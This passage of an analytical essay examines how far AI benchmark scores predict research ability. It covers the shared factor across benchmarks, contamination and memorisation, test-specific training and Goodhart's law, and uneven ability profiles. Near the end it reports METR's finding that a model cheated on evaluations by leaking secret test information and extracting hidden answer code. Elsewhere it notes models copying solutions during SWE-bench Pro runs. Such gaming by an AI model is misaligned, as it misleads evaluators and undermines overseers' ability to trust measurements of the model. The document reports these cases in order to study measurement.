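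The pattern of positive and negative correlations is more informative than their average. With the first component removed, the correlation was still 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. This suggests that some models are relatively better at difficult science and mathematics, and others at routine arithmetic and short programs.

### One ability or many

The general factor would matter most for predicting research if it came from a single ability that also improves research. Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one and explains why a table of scores can't easily show whether the factor comes from such an ability.

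Suppose each benchmark score follows Spearman's equation, with a general factor that accounts for 73% of the variation. The factor is one underlying ability in a deep world, but in a contingent world it could be the developer's budget. A company with more money pays for more mathematics problems, more programming exercises and more practice with tools, each of which improves only one ability. Its models would still do better on every benchmark, and the benchmarks would still correlate at 0.73. The equation, the first component and the results of parallel analysis are the same in both worlds.

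The two worlds differ in what happens to untrained abilities. In a contingent world, if a developer adds only exam training, the model's research ability does not improve. Correlations in past scores would then overstate how well the exam predicts such a model's other abilities, because earlier models with better exam training usually had better training for everything else too.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounted for about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant, and it was high for models that were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their single-number model. Claude models did better than predicted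 on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

Epoch AI's essay takes this as slight evidence for a contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. But this specialisation is also compatible with a large shared ability, since a student who is good at everything can be better at history than at chemistry. None of the ten models is newer than GPT-5, from August 2025, and the companies' priorities may have changed since.

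Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which the essay presents as stronger evidence. If training on mathematics and code improved everything else, developers would have less reason to pay for this data. But they might still pay for it if it was worth the price and happened to improve other abilities too.

A better test would use a benchmark of something unusual that developers had not trained their models for. In a deep world, models with high general scores should do well on it anyway, while in a contingent world their advantage should mostly disappear. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. The essay also suggests that benchmarks on which the best models do badly may attract more attention than those on which they do as well as expected. If so, a collection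 of well-known unusual benchmarks would make the world look more contingent than it is.

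## Knowledge memorised without the skill it signals in people

When a physics student finds the capacitance of a half-filled capacitor in an exam, the examiner usually infers that the student worked it out. A language model can reach the same answer in other ways, and its score doesn't show how it did so.

### Three routes to a right answer

A model can answer an exam question about a half-filled capacitor by item recall, reproducing the answer to that exact question. This requires contamination, which means that test items or close copies of them were in the model's training data. In pattern recall, the model has processed other problems about half-filled capacitors and repeats their steps with the new numbers. In reasoning from knowledge, it starts from the laws of electric fields and derives an answer to a problem unlike those it has processed.

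Students sit exams with new questions, so they can rarely use item recall, and their limited memory restricts pattern recall. They mostly have to reason. A model trained on much of the public internet may be able to use item recall, pattern recall and reasoning.

Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share $r$ of the items and solves each of the others with probability $q$. Its score is

$$s = r + (1-r)\,q$$

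On new problems of the same kind and difficulty, item recall is impossible and the score is just $q$. Comparing the two scores gives

$$r = \frac{s-q}{1-q}$$

A model that scores 90% on a public exam and 60% on a new one would have recalled 75% of the public answers. If it scores 88% on the new exam, the recalled share is still about 17%, so a small drop doesn't prove that a test is uncontaminated. But 88% is a high score on problems the model can't have memorised, and forecasting its performance on new problems requires only that number. The formula can't separate pattern recall from reasoning, because both contribute to $q$.

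### Problems from after the training data ended

The simplest way to find new problems is to use ones that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Melanie Mitchell describes in her essay how GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems from after its cutoff, which is what we would expect if it had been recalling answers to earlier problems.

The later problems could also have been harder. Programming contests record how many people solve each problem, so researchers can check this by comparing problems that contestants found equally hard. A cutoff test goes out of date quickly, because this year's new problems may be in next year's training data.

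### New names and numbers

Researchers can also make new problems from old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the Apple study with the kiwi problem, turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates with slots for names and numbers. Filling each template in 50 ways gave 5,000 problems that need the same steps as the originals.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and 21 of them scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their scores on the new sets. The drop was clear for small models such as Gemma 2 9B and negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one cause, and they hypothesise that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data, which would be pattern recall.

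They also found it worrying that scores varied between sets of 100 problems by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Luck could produce this much variation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard error of its score on 100 problems is 4 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets typically differ by about 18.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the models. An original problem and its 50 versions tend to be hard or easy together, so they don't count as 51 independent observations. With a statistical method that allows for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change.

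The new versions also contain larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple researchers had tried to keep them similar. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so a problem with the numbers 20 and 50 scores 3, and one with 200 and 500 scores 5. In half of the remaining cases, the result was no longer significant after they adjusted for the larger numbers.

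With only 100 original problems, a real drop can easily fail to reach significance. The agreement among 21 of 25 models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they were all tested on the same 100 originals. If those problems were slightly easier because they use smaller numbers, nearly every model would do better on them.

The results on problems with irrelevant details are harder to dismiss. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Phi-3-mini's accuracy on such problems fell by over 65%. Adding eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem to the prompt often didn't help.

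Newer models do much better on these tests. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports a retest with the same 100 problems. The stronger models handled most rewording and reformatting. Distracting material caused a collapse in performance only in GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

Training models to reason before they answer seems to make them less sensitive to changes in their input. In the coding tests of *TREAT* (2025), changes such as misleading comments in the code lowered the performance of DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, by an average of 28.3%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, lost 2.8%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also stayed within 3% of their original performance. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on scientific problems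 over several turns of conversation. Disturbing the conversations in 13 ways lowered the models' average accuracy from 88.7% to 83.2%.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of short programs. GPT-5.2 was right 99.1% of the time on the original benchmark and 79.6% after the researchers changed the inputs. The new inputs can't have been much harder in themselves, because the smaller GPT-5 Nano fell only from 96.8% to 96.6%. Recall of the original answers could explain GPT-5.2's whole drop only if it had memorised about 96% of them, so something else may also have gone wrong.

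### New symbols

A more demanding test keeps the method but changes the rules or symbols. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 plus 62 is 89, but in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, it is 100. Someone who understands carrying can work this out slowly, but someone who has only memorised sums will answer 89.

*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,054 puzzles in which a model sees examples of a transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new input. One rule rearranges a list of 14 items by moving the item in position $i$ to position $3i$, wrapping around at the end of the list. Language models wrote each rule as a program and a second program to reverse it, and the researchers kept a puzzle only if the second program undid the first.

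They then replaced the symbols in the puzzles that don't depend on what the symbols mean, for example writing *a* for 0 and *b* for 1. The rule stays the same, so a solver who has found it should do about as well as before.

| Model | Original symbols | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.5% | 28.5% |
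| GPT-4o mini | 23.9% | 15.1% |

GPT-5 had the highest score with the original symbols, but with the new ones it fell behind Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which kept 95% of its score. The puzzles were new, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have memorised them. It had more probably learned patterns that work only with familiar symbols.

On a subset of the puzzles, people scored 68.5% and the best model scored 39.8%. The size of this gap is uncertain because a few examples can fit more than one rule, and a solver who finds an unintended rule may get the wrong answer. One small model, Qwen3-8B, scored exactly 0% on everything, which looks more like trouble with the answer format than a complete inability to solve puzzles.

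### Defining a concept and using it

A student who can define a haiku can usually also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way people misunderstand concepts. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when identifying examples. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can rule those misunderstandings out.

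They call such a set of questions a keystone. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if a candidate accepts $x$ as a correct use of the concept and 0 otherwise, let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation, and let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone $S$ is a smallest set of questions for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow\ f=f^*$$

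Answering every keystone question correctly guarantees understanding only if the interpretation is in $\mathcal{F}_h$, the set of ways people might interpret the concept. A model might answer them all correctly and still misinterpret the concept in a way no person would. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. (The published rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.) In one case, GPT-4o explained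 an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use, and that the paper it criticises has no human baseline. This gap is serious because the paper's argument depends on people doing better. Experts could also reasonably disagree about some of the psychology examples, which came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The post still expresses doubt that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time.

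Reasoning training didn't clearly solve this problem. DeepSeek-R1 classified examples slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 but failed much more often at editing them (52% compared with 36%). The reasoning models were more consistent, however. When Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example and then judge it in a separate conversation, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and under 2% for o3-mini.

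Those models are now old, but *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. On one benchmark, SimpleToM, models scored 21 to 72 percentage points higher at recognising a character's state of mind than at predicting or judging the character's behaviour. On another, OpenToM, the gap was at most 8.5 points and sometimes slightly negative. Help also closed part of the gap, so some of the models had an ability they didn't use unaided. Whether a model can apply what it can state therefore depends on the model and the task.

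### When passing a test points to memory

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers checked for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of them, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited.

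In 35.5% of the audited tasks, only solutions written in a particular way could pass the tests. One task is to add support for Python's type hints, and its tests require a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a programmer who fixed the problem with a function of any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

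The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that were difficult for o3, not to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. A model that failed those 82 and passed all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time of the audit was already 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

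A pass on a faulty task can be better evidence of memory than of skill. Suppose a model has seen the official fix for 20% of the tasks. On a faulty task, it passes 80% of the time if it has seen the fix and 5% if it hasn't. The probability that it had seen the fix for a faulty task it passed is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.8$$

On a sound task, it might pass 90% of the time with the fix and 75% without, and the same calculation then gives only 23%. These rates are invented, but they show how a fault in the test can reverse what a pass means.

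OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of official fixes, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. The published examples are hand-picked, so they show that the models had seen some of the tasks but not how many.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation a few months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents with human supervision judged 27.4% of them broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports another audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable as written.

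Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Memorised answers are probably only part of the reason. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Some broken tasks also have tests weak enough for an incomplete solution to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions during the test from the projects' records of past changes.

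### High scores that item recall can't explain

Models can also solve problems that didn't exist when they were trained. GPT-4o solved the renumbered problems in *GSM-Symbolic* about as often as the originals. Gemini 3 Pro solved 41% of the puzzles in *A2RBench*. That is far below the human score, but guessing would solve almost none of them, because the answer is usually a whole sequence or grid.

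These results don't rule out pattern recall, since the models may have trained on many similar problems. But a pattern that still works with new names, numbers and symbols is close to what a mathematics teacher would call a method. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting performance on familiar kinds of problem, but it matters more in research, where some problems don't resemble anything in the training data.

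### What recall is worth to a researcher

Broad recall is useful in research even without much reasoning. A biologist may spend weeks on a statistical problem that economists solved decades ago, and a model that has processed both literatures could point this out in seconds. GPT-5.2's memory of Django's release notes gave it an unfair advantage on the test, but the same memory would help a programmer updating an old website.

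Recall helps less with the parts of a project that are new. Suppose a project has ten steps, eight of them with published solutions, and a model recalls all eight perfectly but has only a 30% chance of solving each of the other two. If those chances are independent, the model completes the project 9% of the time. Better recall can't raise that figure, but a 60% chance on each new step would raise it to 36%.

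As with professional certificates, a knowledge score is good evidence that a model can answer more questions of the same kind. It is weaker evidence that the model can use the concepts it defines, and weaker still of how quickly the model learns, because the model has seen far more material than a student has. GPT-6 Astra's 90.4% on physics exam problems would be more informative if someone also tested the model on new versions of the same problems, with different numbers and a few irrelevant details.

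## Training that raises the score more than the ability

When developers train a model for a particular kind of test, practice in the test's format can raise the model's score without an equal gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. Unlike contamination, this test-specific training doesn't require leaked questions, so the model can do well even on questions it has never processed.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

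In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant divide the law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

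Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players. Similarly, if fifty models answer the same 100 questions, the top scorer is probably lucky as well as able, and will tend to do worse on the next 100.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. On SWE-bench Pro, where about 30% of the tasks are broken, better programming alone could raise a score from 30% to 60%, but not from 70% to 80%.

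Causal Goodhart occurs when two things are correlated but raising one doesn't raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer. Training a model to write longer answers, however, won't make them more informative. Similarly, models that do well on multiple-choice history questions usually know more history, but practice at choosing between A, B, C and D doesn't teach them history.

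Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the measure, such as a developer that publishes only its best results, or when the model itself does. The 2022 paper on reward models says its models were too weak to manipulate their scores, but that later systems might become capable of it.

The damage this does depends on how the errors in the scores are distributed. *On Goodhart's law* treats a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the law is very weak. If a few are enormous, the correlation between measure and goal can turn negative among the top scorers. This might happen on a leaderboard if a few developers trained intensively for the test, so that the top places went to the best-prepared models rather than the most capable ones.

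### How unequal preparation weakens a forecast

Suppose a model's exam score is $A + T$, where $A$ is its ability and $T$ is the gain from test-specific training. Its research performance is $A + O$, where $O$ stands for other causes, such as persistence on long projects. The three quantities are independent of one another, and $A$ and $O$ each have a variance of 1. If $T$ has variance $v$, the score has variance $1+v$ and research has variance 2. They share only $A$, so their covariance is 1, and the correlation between them is

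$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1+v)}}$$

If every model has had the same test-specific training, $v$ is 0 and the correlation is 0.71. If $v$ is 3, the models are just as good at research, but the correlation falls to 0.35 and the score accounts for 12.5% of the variation in research performance instead of 50%.

The forecast for a single model changes too. On average, a model's advantage in research is its advantage on the exam divided by $1+v$. A model that scores 4 points above average on the exam should be 4 points above average in research when $v$ is 0, but only 1 point above when $v$ is 3.

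Preparation weakens the correlation between exam scores and research ability only when it differs between models. If every developer added 2 points to its model's score through practice, the exam would rank the models as well as before. But someone who predicted ability with a formula fitted to earlier models without that practice would overestimate each new model by the equivalent of 2 exam points.

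### Coaching students and coaching models

Students also train for tests, but coaching is generally thought to add only tens of points to an SAT total, which runs from 400 to 1,600. Suppose a course adds 30 points and half the candidates take it. Coaching then contributes a variance of 225, compared with about 40,000 for all the scores if their standard deviation is 200. In the example above, this would lower the correlation only from 0.707 to 0.705.

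Models can gain much more. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tuned (trained a little further) models from before November 2023. They used multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare the models for MMLU, and mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. This raised scores by an average of 8.6 percentage points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K.

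The training used little compute compared with pretraining, but the mathematics set had about 600,000 examples. A student who spent five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work.

Practice can also make up for a large difference in model size. Without practice, models began to score above chance on MMLU at around $10^{22}$ operations of pretraining, the scale of the model Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to score above chance at around $6 \times 10^{20}$, the scale of Pythia 410M, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters.

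### How developers prepare a model for a test

The simplest way to raise the score more than the ability is to train on practice material in the test's format. The developers of Qwen and several other models included instructions and responses in their pretraining data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as misconduct. They compare it to training at altitude, which left some runners better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City and which the organisers let everyone do.

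Developers can also use benchmarks to choose ordinary training text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried different mixtures of pretraining data and compared the benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and keeps the 10% of the text that the classifier scores highest. Both approaches let the benchmark influence what a model learns, even if the model never processes a test question.

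For agentic tasks, developers build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with a program that scores the result. They can model these on a benchmark's tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near duplicates and similar meanings. A check like this can find copied or reworded tasks, but it may miss a training task that prepares a model for a test by calling for the same routine on a different problem.

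A developer can even raise its published score without further training, by testing several variants of a model and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of responses, and that one company tested 27 private variants. If 27 variants were equally good and their ratings had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be genuine.

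People who take admissions tests can't do most of this. Krakauer points out that AI companies optimise for known benchmarks and benchmark designers know what current models can do, a feedback loop that psychological testing lacks.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Outsiders rarely know how a developer has trained a model, so they can't subtract the effect of test-specific training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same practice before testing it. Their main comparison covered 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Base models have had pretraining but no separate training as assistants.

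Models from after November 2023 initially did much better than older ones with the same pretraining compute, by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Once every model had been given the same practice, the difference on each test was about half a point and no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar training.

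To find out what the newer models had learned, the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. These tests normally don't show the model the answer options, and its answer is whichever option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Their lead on MMLU nearly disappeared when the options weren't listed. The newer models therefore seem to have scored higher on MMLU largely because they were better at multiple choice, not because they knew more.

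These models are now old and small, but a similar effect appears with reinforcement learning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math base models with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. The trained versions of the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, had an average published lead of 27 points over the base model.

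Wang and Heckel then gave all the models the same short course of reinforcement learning. The models trained first on one problem with its correct answer, then on the benchmark questions without the official answers. In this second stage, training rewarded whichever answer a model gave most often. The 27-point lead nearly disappeared, and the base model did better than several of the trained versions. When they trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the scores on both halves were almost the same, so the models had not merely adapted to particular questions.

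One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. Its developers trained these small models on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel suggest that this training can improve reasoning itself.

### What the shared ranking says about a common ability

If unequal preparation weakens the correlations between tests, equal preparation should strengthen them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) checked this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by fine-tuning each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 models.

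They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so if we ignore ties, two benchmarks ranked an average of 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a question-answering test, had ranked models very differently from the other benchmarks, but its average $\tau$ with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

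After fine-tuning, the first principal component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. The fine-tuning probably didn't create this common ranking. Before fine-tuning, the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted new text from 2025. Among base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78. The agreement was weaker (0.51) for models that had already been trained as assistants.

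We can use these results to estimate roughly how much preparation varies. If scores are normally distributed, the formula $r = \sin(\pi\tau/2)$ converts a $\tau$ of 0.52 to an ordinary correlation of 0.73, and a $\tau$ of 0.76 to 0.93. Suppose each benchmark score is again $A + T$, with an independent $T$ for each benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is then $1/(1+v)$, so $v$ is 0.37 before the fine-tuning and 0.08 after it. Unequal preparation would therefore account for a variance of about 0.3, far less than the 3 in the earlier example.

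But ability varied a great deal among these models, because the largest had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. It would vary less among models of similar size. If its variance were a tenth as large and preparation varied as much as before, the ratio between the two would be 3, as in the example. Test-specific training may therefore matter a great deal when we compare leading models with one another, even if it matters little when we compare a tiny model with a large one.

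The models also varied in size, and the first component rises with pretraining compute, so it could reflect a single ability that grows with compute or many separate abilities that each do. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the benchmarks were multiple-choice or similar. The results are good evidence that unequal preparation had hidden much of the agreement between short tests, but they don't establish that the common ranking extends to research.

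Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a model does after training for a task, which they call its potential. Potential might matter to someone choosing a model to train for laboratory work, but someone using a model as it is needs to know its current performance, including any advantage from practice.

### When the model games the test

Cheating is the extreme case, because it can raise a score without improving the ability at all. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

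METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
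|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often the model cheats.

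Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest is about 24 times as long. METR judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 was not far beyond its rivals at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

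Finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill that could be useful in computer security. But this skill is a poor reason to expect good research, because a scientist who finds a way to make an experiment look successful hasn't made a discovery.

### Can training for tests produce the ability?

A developer could reply that people also acquire abilities through practice. A student who works through every past physics exam will probably learn some physics, and a model trained on enough varied tests might become good at whatever the tests have in common.

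If two models do equally well after the same practice, the practice may have removed an unfair advantage, or it may have taught the weaker model something the stronger one had already learned. The experiments with equal preparation can't rule out the second explanation. In the MMLU experiments, the first fits better, because the newer models' lead depended on the format. It also fits Wang and Heckel's results fairly well, since one solved problem and a set of questions without answers seem unlikely to teach much new mathematics. But 600,000 mathematics problems could well have taught the older models some mathematics in addition to the style of GSM8K.

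We can add this possibility to the arithmetic. Suppose each point that training adds to the exam score also adds $k$ points to research performance, which becomes $A + kT + O$. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{1+kv}{\sqrt{(1+v)(2+k^2v)}}$$

With $v$ at 3, the correlation is 0.35 if nothing transfers. It returns to 0.71 when $k$ is about 0.41 and reaches 0.75 when $k$ is 0.5. Training for the exam would therefore not weaken the forecast if at least about two fifths of the gain carried over to research.

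None of these studies measured $k$ for research, and their evidence on transfer to other tests is mixed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice on one set of multiple-choice questions also removed the newer models' lead on ARC and HellaSwag, but probably only skill with the format transferred. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was much less sensitive than DeepSeek-V3 to misleading comments in code, which suggests that reinforcement learning can bring some wider benefit. But most of the gains that Wang and Heckel examined disappeared when the models were equally prepared, even on mathematics, the subject the models had trained on.

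Transfer is also hard to test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, gives an agent five training tasks and then five new ones in the same simulated company. If the training tasks show the exact procedure the new tasks require, the agent can improve by reusing a template. If the two sets are unrelated, a failure to improve shows only that the agent had nothing relevant to learn from. *GDPevo* therefore spreads simple rules across the training tasks and combines them differently in the new ones.

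Developers may not need much transfer if they can train for nearly everything. Epoch AI doubts that this strategy has any limit in principle, but notes that without transfer, developers would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark.

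## Uneven ability profiles and what tests take for granted

If developers have to improve each ability separately, a model can end up far better than people at the abilities its developers worked on and far worse at others. Researchers often call such a model jagged.

### From a jagged frontier to a jagged model

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The frontier is the boundary between tasks where AI helps and those where it does harm.

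That frontier describes people working with AI, so it depends partly on how well they use the AI. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used the term "jagged intelligence" for the models themselves. According to *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026), he wrote that the models do some things extremely well by human standards and fail catastrophically at others, and that it isn't always obvious which is which. Metz also reports that when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, they told him to walk.

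Karpathy contrasted this with the human brain, where he thought knowledge and problem-solving skills were highly correlated and improved together from birth to adulthood. But test scores correlate more strongly across models, where Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73, than across people, where the correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50. A model can still be jagged in Karpathy's sense, because a correlation across models doesn't compare any of them with people.

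### What makes a profile uneven

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes jaggedness as high competence on some tasks and high error on others. Error rates alone can't show that a model is uneven compared with people, because some tasks are harder for everyone. A model that scores 95% in spelling and 40% in quantum mechanics has an ordinary profile if people average 96% and 41%.

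We therefore need a human baseline for every task. If $x_t$ is the model's score on task $t$, then $F_t(x_t)$ is the share of people in a comparison group who score lower. These percentiles form the model's profile, which is uneven if they are much further apart than a typical person's. The comparison group matters as much as it did for GPT-4's bar exam result. A model can match the general public on two tests but be far behind physicists on one of them.

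People have uneven profiles too. Suppose that scores on two tests follow normal distributions and correlate at $r$. If we rescale both to a standard deviation of 1, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $r$ at 0.5, the gap between a person's two rescaled scores has a standard deviation of 1, so a gap of that size is not unusual. A model at the 90th percentile on one test and the 6th on the other has rescaled scores of 1.28 and −1.55, a gap of 2.84. Fewer than one person in 200 has a gap that wide.

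### How a strong general factor can coexist with uneven profiles

Suppose three models take the same two tests and we compare each with people:

| Model | Percentile on test 1 | Percentile on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70th | 2nd |
| B | 80th | 4th |
| C | 90th | 6th |

Each gain of ten percentiles on test 1 comes with a gain of two on test 2, so the correlation is exactly 1 and a single factor accounts for all the variation, even though every one of these profiles is very uneven. The formula for the correlation subtracts each test's average across the models, here 80 and 4, which removes the gap of 76 between them. A factor analysis of models' scores therefore can't detect this kind of unevenness, however many models it includes.

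Suppose a job requires at least the human median on both tests. Test 1 ranks the models correctly, but someone who hired model C because it scored at the 90th percentile on that test would get a model that falls below the median on test 2. The same decision would usually work out with people, because if the tests correlate at 0.5, a person at the 90th percentile on test 1 has a 77% chance of being above the median on test 2. Averaging the two results doesn't help, since model C's average percentile is 48, which makes it look like a person who is about average at both.

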